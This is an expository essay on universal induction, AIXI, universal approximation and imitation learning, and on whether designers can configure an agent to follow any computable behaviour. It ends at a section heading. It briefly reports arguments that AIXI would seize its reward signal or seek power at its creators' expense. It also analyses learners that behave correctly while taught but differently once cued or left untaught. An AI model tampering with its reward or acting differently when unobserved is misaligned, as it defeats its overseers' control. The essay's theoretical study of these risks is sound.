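# What learning agents can be configured to do: limits from universal induction and universal approximation

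## Universal prediction, AIXI and universal approximation

A learning agent is a program that takes actions, receives information in return and adjusts its later actions accordingly. Theorists have proved some very general results about such programs. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that, with enough data, comes to predict any sequence a computer could generate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned the method into an agent, AIXI. Universal approximation theorems show that neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems, can approximate almost any function as closely as desired. If a learner can predict or represent anything, can the people who build and train it make it do anything?

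### Policies, rewards and bias

The usual model of an agent is a loop. At each step $t$ the agent puts out an action $a_t$ and gets back a percept $e_t$. The percept has two parts: an observation (a camera image, say, or a line of text) and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how things are going. The *history* is the whole record up to that point, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, take rewards between 0 and 1 and define the return from time $t$ onwards as

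$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the return one should expect from following $\pi$ there.

The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. For an agent with two actions and two possible percepts, a deterministic policy over three steps specifies the first action, the second action after each of two percepts, and the third after each of four pairs of percepts. These seven binary choices give 128 policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 choices and roughly $10^{308}$ policies. *Configuring* an agent means choosing its prior (the weights it gives to hypotheses before any data), architecture, training data, reward or prompt so that it follows one desired policy.

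Data alone never determines a single prediction or policy. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of the IQ-test sequence 1, 4, 9, 16. The rules $n^2$ and $n^2 + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ both fit these four terms, but the first gives 25 as the next term and the second gives 49. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one rule over the other, and without such a preference it could not predict at all.

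### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's hypotheses were all the programs for a fixed universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate every other computer. Each program is a string of bits that prints a string when run, and it may go on printing for ever. A sequence is *computable* if some program prints it. The digits of π look random but are computable.

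*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives a weight for each program from indifference. Suppose that the world runs on some program of at most $\ell$ bits, and that there is no reason to favour any program. There are $2^\ell$ strings of $\ell$ bits, so each gets probability $2^{-\ell}$. A program $p$ shorter than $\ell$ can be padded to $\ell$ bits with any filler without changing its output. This gives $2^{\ell - \text{length}(p)}$ copies of $p$, whose total weight is $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$, which does not depend on $\ell$. Treating all strings equally therefore favours short programs, and each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is also the probability of producing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

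The universal probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs that print it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$, and the sum counts each program once, leaving out copies padded with extra bits. The prediction for the next symbol $a$ is $M(a \mid x) = M(xa)/M(x)$. This is a simple form of Bayes' rule, in which programs whose output contradicts the data drop out and the rest keep their relative weights.

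Suppose only three programs exist: a 3-bit program that prints zeros forever, a 5-bit program that prints 010101…, and a 6-bit program that prints three zeros and then ones forever. Their weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64. After a first 0, all three remain, and the mixture assigns probability 9/11 to another 0. A second 0 rules out the alternating program. After a third 0, the mixture assigns probability 8/9 to a fourth. If a 1 comes instead, only the 6-bit program remains and every later prediction is right.

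Many real sources are noisy, and a second form of the mixture handles them directly. It averages over all the probability distributions $\nu$ that programs can generate (strictly, over a slightly wider class) and gives each the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

$K$ is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on $U$. A row of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical random number of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two forms agree up to a constant factor because a mixture of deterministic hypotheses can make probabilistic predictions. For example, someone who is 60 per cent sure that the cat is behind the left door and the dog behind the right has combined two fully determined worlds into one uncertain forecast.

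### Dominance and the bound on error

The guarantee for this predictor rests on one short observation. No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. If $\mu$ is the true source, then

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

The mixture gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source gives it. This property is called *dominance*.

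To turn dominance into a bound on error one needs a measure of error, and log loss is the convenient one. If a predictor gave probability $q$ to the symbol that then appeared, its loss on that symbol is $-\ln q$. Losses on successive symbols add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality and averaging over strings from $\mu$ gives

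$$\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} = K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The left-hand side is the total amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds that of a predictor given the true distribution from the start. The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the expected excess per symbol tends to zero as observations accumulate, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes.

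A source whose shortest program has 100 bits has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this weight, so the total expected excess log loss is at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69.3 nats, however many symbols are predicted. (A nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms, and 69.3 nats equal about 100 bits.) Over a million symbols, this averages less than 0.0001 nats per symbol. If the source is deterministic and prints bits, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit of log loss.

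The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. A source can behave simply for a long time and then change, like the 6-bit program above, and some of the errors then come late. How much past data helps depends on what it has in common with future data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one intricate image with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound initially allows on the order of a million errors. Once the full image has appeared, very few further errors are possible, because the rest of the sequence repeats it.

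The mixture's loss exceeds that of any rival machine by at most the number of bits it takes to encode that machine on $U$. A rival can still do better on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a machine that only ever predicts zeros has no loss on a string of zeros, while the mixture has some. Hutter argues in his 2006 paper that the bound can hardly be improved. Any other computable prior with a short description improves it by at most a constant, and for most sources a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

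The result extends to decisions that don't affect the sequence, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assigns each decision a loss between 0 and 1 and compares a chooser who uses the mixture with one who knows the true distribution $\mu$. If the informed chooser's total expected loss is $L$, the other's exceeds it by at most $2K(\mu)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{L\,K(\mu)\ln 2}$. When $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits and $L = 10{,}000$, the excess is at most about 1,800, and as a share of $L$ it shrinks as $L$ grows. The bound doesn't cover most of what people want agents to do, because those tasks involve decisions that affect the sequence.

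### How much the choice of machine matters

All of this depends on $U$, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. Let $V$ be a second universal machine, and suppose that an interpreter of $c$ bits lets $U$ run $V$'s programs. Put the interpreter in front of any program for $V$ and the result is a program for $U$. Hence

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

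with the same $c$ for every $x$. The argument works in the other direction too, with a constant of its own. If a source takes 100 bits on $V$ and the interpreter takes 300, the source takes at most 400 bits on $U$. The error bound rises from 69.3 to 277.3 nats, which is worse but still finite, and still independent of how long the sequence runs.

This is more reassuring the smaller $c$ is. Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for such a constant, allows that $2^{30}$ may be, and rejects $2^{500}$. At $2^{30}$ bits, the mixture could lose a billion bits more than before and the theorem would still hold. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as pathological and ask for a "natural" one, meaning one with a short interpreter on a reference machine that everybody accepts. No such reference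 machine exists, and they admit that looking for the most natural one is circular.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses a simple example to show why the choice of encoding matters. A closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One valid code first separates fruit from vegetables, then apples from oranges. Assigning equal probability to each branch gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. Another valid code has one letter for each object, so assigning equal probability to each letter gives the carrot 1/3. In sequence prediction, enough data eventually outweighs such a difference.

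### AIXI

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so its hypotheses have to respond to actions. Hutter's construction keeps the mixture and replaces sources by environments. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability for the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The universal mixture over environments is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

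where the double bar marks the actions as inputs, which have no probabilities of their own. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward under this mixture:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi.$$

For an agent that acts until step $m$, the choice at step $t$ written out in full is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big]\sum_\nu w_\nu(h_{<t})\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j \mid h_{<j}a_j).$$

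The formula is easiest to read from the right. The sum over $\nu$ is the mixture's probability for one possible future, where $w_\nu(h_{<t})$ is each environment's weight after Bayesian updating on the history. The bracket is the discounted reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the last step, averaging over percepts and maximising over actions, because the agent can choose only its actions.

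Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives the same expression without the discount. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) includes the discount but places the sum over environments to the left of the later maxima. Read literally, that order would let the agent choose its later actions as if the environment were already identified, so Hutter's order is preferable.

Suppose that only two environments are possible, each with two levers. In the first, which has a 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever 0. In the second, which has a 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The prior weights are 4 to 1, so the first environment has probability 0.8 and AIXI pulls the left lever. If it receives a reward of 1, it rules out the second environment and keeps pulling the left lever. Otherwise, it switches permanently to the right lever. If the program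 lengths were swapped, AIXI would start with the right lever. Starting with the wrong lever loses only one step's reward, because pulling either lever reveals which environment is real.

Hutter showed in 2003 that the universal mixture's predictions still converge to the true ones when actions enter as inputs, but he also noted that no active agent can have a loss bound like the one for passive prediction. AIXI is instead optimal on average, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how this makes AIXI the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence, though neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Much of this follows from AIXI's definition as the policy that maximises that average.

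Kim and Lee define an agent that also uses universal induction but, unlike AIXI, has no model of its environment. It uses a mixture to predict its own future return after each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random move. They prove that, for any margin $\varepsilon$, suitable settings bring this agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value in the long run. The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own returns, which depends on how the agent behaves.

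### Universal approximation

Most agents that people train are neural networks, which are general in a different sense. According to a universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error, a large enough network of a type that meets the theorem's conditions has weights that keep its output within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The theorem does not provide a way to find those weights.

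In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network trained on sequences from many sources, each drawn at random from a prior $w$. If the network is expressive enough and training reaches the lowest possible average log loss, its predictions are exactly those of the Bayesian mixture under $w$. With a universal prior, this mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor.

Real training stops short of the minimum. Let $\eta$ be the remaining gap, in bits of total expected log loss. Li and Teng prove that the network's total squared prediction error on a source of weight $w_\mu$ is at most a constant times

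$$\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu},$$

and that the second term is no artefact of the proof: for infinitely many sources, some predictor with a gap of $\eta$ comes that close to the limit. Take a source of weight $2^{-20}$ and a gap of a thousandth of a bit. For the exact mixture the total error is at most about 14. For the approximation the bound is about 1,170. With the 100-bit source from before, $\eta/w_\mu$ is above $10^{27}$, and the guarantee is worthless.

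The construction behind this uses an opening string to which the mixture gives a tiny probability $q$, and a network that predicts at random for $N$ steps after that opening. Averaged over the training distribution, the random predictions add at most $qN$ bits of loss, which training can easily miss. But in the one environment that always begins with that opening, the network makes $N$ bad predictions in a row. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, the excess error is only of order $\eta$. A low training loss is therefore good evidence that a network predicts well in common situations, but very weak evidence that it does so in rare ones. Li and Teng see this as a reason for fine-tuning and for synthetic data aimed at important but uncommon tasks.

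### Representable, learnable, specifiable

Arguments about what a general learner can do often conflate three claims. A behaviour is *representable* if some setting of the agent's parameters, or some program the agent could run, produces it. It is *learnable* if the training procedure finds it from a feasible amount of data and computation. It is *specifiable* if a designer can write down data, a reward or an instruction that picks out that behaviour rather than a similar one.

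Some behaviours that a program can represent can only be learned by memorising them. One example is a policy that answers yes or no to each of $2^{40}$ questions, where coin tosses fixed the answers. A program can store the answers in a table of about 137 gigabytes. But the answers have no pattern, so a learner can only guess each one until it has seen it, and the loss bound even for Solomonoff's predictor is about a trillion bits. Teaching this policy therefore requires giving the learner the whole table.

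A task can be hard to specify even when it can be learned. Hutter remarks in the introduction to his 2003 paper that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is already a challenge to define those tasks well. In chess, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough to define the task. Human drivers show that competent driving can be represented and learned, at least by brains, but that doesn't give us a formula that ranks every possible drive correctly. Conversely, "report whether a given program will ever stop" is a complete one-line specification that no computable policy satisfies.

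Universal approximation theorems concern only representation. Solomonoff's bound concerns learning but does not account for computation. AIXI's definition takes the reward signal as given, so someone must first solve the problem of specification.

### Two views

On one view, a sufficiently general learner will take on any computable behaviour if someone supplies the right data and rewards, because evidence overrides its prior. Hutter (2012) comes close to this view, claiming that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and that even crude teachers would suffice as long as the reward tends in the right direction. This claim depends heavily on which tasks count as "learnable".

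On the other view, a learner's inductive bias determines what it does, however general the learner is. Leike and Hutter (2015) state this view most sharply, though Hutter is also an author of the best arguments for the opposing view. Their paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concludes that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts the consequence that AIXI may never come to act optimally under a bad universal prior.

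The two views differ on four questions. The first is computability, or how much of what is true of an ideal agent is also true of one that can run on a computer. The second is representation, or which policies a network of a given design can express. The third is which policy training produces when many fit the same data. The fourth is whether reward can teach a new behaviour to a model already trained on a large body of data, or can only increase how often the model does things it would sometimes have done anyway.

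## The case that a learner can be taught any computable behaviour

The simplest argument that designers can give a capable agent any behaviour they like starts from the definition of AIXI, which includes a reward but does not restrict what the reward is for. A designer could reward the agent for losing chess games instead of winning them without changing the mixture over environments, the updating or the planning.

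### The reward as a free input

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses this fact to defend the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas it may want money or power only as a means. Intelligence here is just the ability to achieve goals in varied situations.

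Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore defends the thesis only for goals that are of manageable complexity and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI. For any goal whose achievement can be measured, a designer can reward the agent when the world is in a desired state and withhold the reward when it isn't. AIXI pursues that reward as well as it would pursue any other. Since no computer can run AIXI, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the goal there. Such an agent couldn't exist, but if it would succeed at this task,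 the AI it would design is a possible program.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion must hold that there is some goal no efficient real-world program could pursue. Armstrong points out that they must then also hold that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build such a program would fail, and that no course of reinforcement learning or evolution would ever produce one. These claims are hard to believe, but the argument shows only that the behaviour is representable, not that it is learnable. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those he argues only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals.

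The reward can also differ from the goal behind it. AIXI maximises the reward signal, so it would take over the device that sends the signal if doing so would get it a higher one. Yudkowsky (2015) lists seizing control of the reward signal among the things that AIXI illustrates, along with the orthogonality thesis. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider it arguable that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

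Wyeth and Hutter therefore replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every *continuous* utility function, meaning one that gives nearly the same score to any two histories that agree for long enough. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/n$ for first pressing a button at step $n$, and 0 for never pressing it. No policy is optimal, because the agent could always get more by pressing the button one step later, but gets 0 if it waits forever.

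This change lets the designer specify much more than a reward signal, but it also brings new choices. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history, which one can read as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction with no reward. If rewards halve in value at each step and nothing counts after the end, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. A designer could make the risky action the better choice by assigning a high utility to histories that break off.

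### Paying an agent to match a policy

A goal usually leaves many of the agent's actions open. A designer who wants one particular policy $\pi$ can use a reward that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define for any deterministic policy:

$$R_\pi(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

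They write this with a state in place of the history $h$, and note that the state may contain the whole history. This matters because rewards that depend only on the current situation cannot express every task. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then follows $\pi$ exactly, and planning ahead does not change what it does. Under the discounted return defined earlier, matching $\pi$ at every step yields 1, the maximum for any policy, and a mismatch $k$ steps from now reduces the return by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$.

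The earlier agent with two actions, two percepts and three steps has 128 deterministic policies. If both percepts are possible at every step, the matching reward has exactly one optimal policy among the 128. If the environment is deterministic, only three of a policy's seven choices ever come up. Sixteen policies then tie for best, and they differ only in situations that never arise.

The construction doesn't work as well for policies that randomise, because such a policy can tie for best but can never be the only best policy. Suppose a designer wants the agent to go left 70 per cent of the time. If one direction has the higher expected return, the agent should always go that way. If the two returns are equal, every other mixture is just as good as the 70 per cent one.

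Armstrong and Mindermann introduced the matching reward to show how little behaviour reveals about preferences. An agent that minimises $-R_\pi$ also follows $\pi$, and so does one that ignores rewards and has $\pi$ built in. They argue that these odd explanations are among the simplest that fit the behaviour, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* raises the same worry with the example of a creature that merely twitches, since some utility function gives its highest score to exactly those twitches. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so knowing that a policy is optimal in this sense tells us nothing about how easy it is to teach.

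A more practical objection is that computing the matching reward requires knowing $\pi(h)$ for every history $h$ that comes up. A program that computes the reward must contain a program for the policy, or something equivalent, and a designer who has that program could run it without the learner. Normally a reward is useful because it is much shorter than the policy it leads to. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has managed to write down how a grandmaster chooses moves. The matching reward offers no such saving, so the designer still has to specify the policy.

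The objection is right about designers who already have the policy as a program, but it has less force when the policy exists only in somebody's head. A driving instructor can show or recognise the right move at a junction without being able to write down the rule behind it, and a learner that picked up this rule from examples would be useful. Leike and Hutter install a policy differently, with a dogmatic prior that makes every departure from it look dangerous, but this also requires having the policy in advance. The questions are whether examples are enough, and whether a learner that predicts the instructor's moves well will also make them when it has to drive.

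### Hypotheses that generate whole interactions

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proves a theorem about teaching a learner any computable behaviour. Ortega's agent, which has no reward to maximise, predicts what comes next in an interaction and, on its turn, acts by sampling from its own prediction. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)* (Ortega, 2026) compares this to learning to cook beside a chef, who sometimes makes the next move and sometimes leaves it to the learner.

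Ortega's hypotheses are programs that generate the whole transcript, including the actions, whereas AIXI's predict only percepts. Each program $p$ gives a probability $\nu_p(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ for the next action and $\nu_p(o_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for the observation that follows. Short programs get more prior weight $w(p)$, as in Solomonoff's mixture. An action can be anything from a single symbol to a complete command or a piece of software. Observations may include rewards, demonstrations, instructions and error messages, but rewards have no special role. Ortega calls everything the agent interacts with "the world", including any teacher.

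Since these programs assign probabilities to actions, the agent could mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about which program is right. Suppose that two programs have equal weight and agree about every observation, but one gives the left lever a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The agent is then equally likely to pull the left or right lever first. If it pulls the left lever and treats this as evidence, the weight of the first program rises to 0.9, and the probability of pulling left again rises to 0.82. After a second left pull, the weight is almost 0.99, although the agent has received no information that favours either program.

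Ortega's remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, in the sense familiar from the study of causality. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" learns nothing about the weather from its position. Accordingly, only observations change the weights:

$$w(p \mid h_{\le t}) \;\propto\; w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

In the lever example both programs keep a weight of 1/2, however often the agent goes left. To act, the agent averages the programs' action probabilities:

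$$\pi(a \mid h_{\le t}) = \sum_p w(p \mid h_{\le t})\,\nu_p(a \mid h_{\le t}).$$

This amounts to drawing one program at random according to its current weight and doing what that program would do.

The rule also avoids a problem with AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the use of the universal distribution to model actions and percepts together. AIXI does not sample its actions from its beliefs, and those actions are harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class. The joint history therefore comes from a process that none of the hypotheses describes. Ortega's agent samples its actions from its beliefs and never scores a hypothesis on how well it predicted those actions. His theorem requires only that the hypotheses include the world's program.

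### Why the agent must not know whose turn it is

If actions are excluded from the evidence, no observation can distinguish between two programs that predict the same observations but disagree about what the agent should do. Something therefore has to connect what the agent observes with what it does.

Ortega illustrates the problem with a list of questions and answers whose last answer is missing. An agent that has learned to predict the answers could fill the gap with its prediction. But suppose that a signal comes before each answer, either "watch" if the world will show the answer or "your turn" if the agent has to supply it. A program that gives the right answer after "watch" and nonsense after "your turn" predicts the answers the agent has seen just as well as a program that is always right.

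His solution is a random *gate* that determines who writes each action. Actions are due at certain points in the transcript, called slots. With probability $\rho_i$, the agent writes the action at slot $i$. Otherwise the world writes it, and the agent observes a demonstration, which counts as evidence. When the agent writes, the target is the action the world would have written. The agent never sees this target and gets no feedback on its attempt. It has to settle on its probabilities for the action before it finds out whether it is watching or acting.

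The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The probability $\rho_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the agent has already seen.
- Given that history, the coin is independent of what the world would write in the slot.
- The result of the coin holds until the action is complete.
- The agent has to act infinitely often.
- The world runs on a single program from the agent's hypothesis class, and this program never stops.

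*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) already described a Bayesian imitator with a countable set of models, in which a bit at each step records whether the learner queries the demonstrator. Ortega uses a universal mixture for the imitation, and the proof relies mainly on the random assignment of turns.

### The bound on mistakes

Let $\Delta_i$ be the expected extra log loss at slot $i$ of the agent's prediction, compared with that of a predictor who knows the world's program. This number depends only on the history before the slot, so it is already fixed when the coin falls. With probability $\rho_i$ it counts towards the slots where the agent acts, and with probability $1-\rho_i$ towards those where it watches. The expected contributions are $\rho_i\Delta_i$ and $(1-\rho_i)\Delta_i$, and the first is $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$ times the second. Adding up over all slots gives Ortega's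 *transfer lemma*:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i\,:\,\text{agent acts}}\Delta_i\Big] = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i\,:\,\text{agent watches}}\frac{\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}\,\Delta_i\Big].$$

For example, if the agent acts in three slots out of four, its expected total error when acting is three times its expected total error when watching. This step holds for any predictor that uses the same probabilities in both roles, not only for Solomonoff induction.

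Solomonoff induction comes in to bound the right-hand side. Demonstrations are part of what the world writes, and the mixture's dominance limits its total excess log loss on everything the world writes to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the world's program. The excess on the demonstrations alone cannot be larger, because the rest of the text contributes an expected excess of at least zero. If the ratio $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$ never exceeds some number $r$, the two steps together give Theorem 3:

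$$\sum_t \mathbf{E}[D_t] \le r\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

Here $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world's and the agent's probabilities for the action, or equivalently the expected extra log loss. The sum runs over the infinite sequence of slots in which the agent acts, and the bound is finite.

Corollary 4 uses the theorem's bound on divergence to bound the expected number of mistakes. If the world would write one definite action, and the agent gives it probability $q$, the divergence is $-\ln q$. The agent does something else with probability $1-q$, which is never more than $-\ln q$. So the expected number of mistakes over the whole infinite interaction is at most the bound in the theorem.

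For a world whose program has 100 bits, $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is again about 69.3. If a fair coin decides who acts, the agent makes at most 69.3 mismatches in expectation. If the agent acts nine times out of ten, $r$ is 9 and the limit rises to about 624. If it acts one time in ten, the limit falls to 7.7. For a world that itself acts at random, the corollary limits the expected number of slots in which the agent's and the world's probabilities differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on some set of actions. That number is at most $r\ln(1/w_\mu)/2\varepsilon^2$, which is about 3,466 for a 100-bit program, a fair coin and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

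Like Solomonoff's bound, these limits don't determine when the mistakes occur. With a gate probability of 0.9, the agent acts about 900 times in the first thousand slots, and a limit of 624 mismatches would allow most of those actions to be wrong. Over a million slots, the same 624 mismatches would be less than 0.07 per cent of its actions. The 100 bits must also describe the entire world, including whatever decides which questions come up. The program for a cooking lesson in a real kitchen is far longer than 100 bits, and every bit raises the limit on mismatches, even though most of the program is irrelevant to what the chef does next.

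### Any computable function, and several at once

Theorem 3 assumes a world that demonstrates the behaviour. In Corollary 5, Ortega shows that such a world exists for every computable function from prompts to actions, including functions that only assign probabilities to actions. The world writes a prompt $u$, the gate tosses its coin, and if the coin selects the world, the world computes the function and writes the answer. It goes through the prompts in an order that repeats each one infinitely often, such as 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3. This world runs on a single program that satisfies all the conditions above, so the bound applies.

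The result also covers answers the agent has not memorised. In the order just given, a million slots contain about 1,400 different prompts. With a fair coin, the agent has to answer roughly 700 of these the first time it meets them. If the world's program has 100 bits, the agent is expected to get at most 69.3 of those answers wrong, so it must get about nine in ten right without having seen the answer. It can do so only because a 100-bit rule is regular enough for the agent to infer it from the other prompts.

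For functions without such regularity, the corollary is true but guarantees very little. The earlier table of $2^{40}$ coin-toss answers is a computable function, and its bound with a fair coin is about 760 billion mismatches. "Any computable behaviour" is therefore accurate as a statement about the limit, but the amount of teaching a behaviour needs grows with the length of its description.

Corollary 6 divides the prompts into several classes, each with its own rule. If a prompt describes a small planning problem, the rule might be to give the plan with the highest expected reward, or the best plan that never violates a given safety constraint. If a prompt contains a set of written rules, the agent might have to choose an action that respects them. Other classes could require a program that passes given tests, or a suitable reply in a conversation, such as an apology or a refusal. The agent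 learns both the rules and when each applies. Mathematically this adds little to Corollary 5, since a finite collection of computable rules with a computable way of choosing among them is itself a computable rule. But it matters for the debate about goals, because an agent that imitates can come to behave like a reward maximiser on some prompts and like a rule-follower on others, without anyone having to find a single reward that covers both.

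In the proof, the world supplies the answers by computing the wanted function directly, so one can object, as with the matching reward, that whoever can build this world already has the behaviour. The earlier reply also applies here, and is rather stronger, because the theorem holds however the world produces its demonstrations, as long as some program would generate them. A person who can perform the task could therefore provide them, if one accepts that a person, together with the rest of the world, follows computable laws.

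### Where demonstrations fail to carry over

The independence condition rules out a teacher who decides whether to show an answer based on what the answer is. Ortega calls this selection bias. Suppose the right answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the teacher shows it when it is "yes" but asks the learner when it is "no". The learner sees only "yes" and soon predicts it with near certainty. It predicts the teacher's answers very well, but it also answers "yes" when asked, which is wrong because the teacher asks only when the answer is "no".

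Ortega's summary gives a milder example, in which the demonstrations are mostly easy cases but the agent has to act mostly in hard ones. The damage depends on whether the agent can see the difficulty in advance. If it can, the gate probability is allowed to depend on that difficulty. A teacher who demonstrates only one in every thousand hard cases makes $r$ equal to 999, which raises the limit for the 100-bit world to a large but finite 69,000 or so mismatches. A teacher who never demonstrates a hard case makes $\rho_i$ equal to 1 in those cases, which leaves no bound on mismatches.

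Cues that reveal whose turn it is have the same effect. Suppose "your turn" appears before every slot in which the agent must act and never before a demonstration. Program A always gives the right answer. Program B, which is 3 bits longer, gives the right answer in demonstrations and a wrong one after the cue. If these are the only two candidates, A has a weight of 8/9 and B a weight of 1/9. These weights never change, because no demonstration ever follows the cue, so the agent gets one in nine of its actions wrong forever. The prior alone determines what the agent does after the cue. The cue would do no harm if it sometimes appeared before demonstrations too, because B would then make a wrong prediction and lose its weight.

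A teacher who stops teaching creates the same situation. The ratio $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$ stays bounded only if demonstrations keep coming at some minimum rate for as long as the agent acts. Suppose they end after the first million slots. A program that follows the teacher until then and afterwards does something else will never be detected, unless the world's responses to the agent's actions happen to expose it. If the switch takes an extra 20 bits to describe, this program has about a millionth of the weight of the correct one. The preference for short programs keeps the danger from any single late switch small, but no further evidence will remove it. Systems trained on examples and then released without a teacher are in this position.

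### What the theorem leaves out

Ortega says explicitly that his results don't show that the agent maximises reward. The agent learns to do what the world would have done in its place, so in a mediocre chef's kitchen it becomes a mediocre cook. It can learn to maximise reward if the world demonstrates how, but then it does so because of the demonstrations.

He also offers no guarantee of safety. The bound limits how many times the agent departs from the target, but not how serious the consequences are. One of the 69 mismatches might set the kitchen on fire. The target would then be whatever the chef does in a burning kitchen, and the agent might imitate that perfectly. The demonstrated behaviour may also be harmful, in which case a perfect imitator is harmful too.

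Finally, no computer can run the agent. Ortega assumes a procedure that samples the next symbol from the universal mixture, and he notes that for any computable agent there is some computable interaction in which it fails. In his summary he says that language models only approximate this kind of prediction, with finite models and finite training. He attributes their success to the structure of their data and of the interactions in which people use them.

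## The case that the prior decides what an agent does

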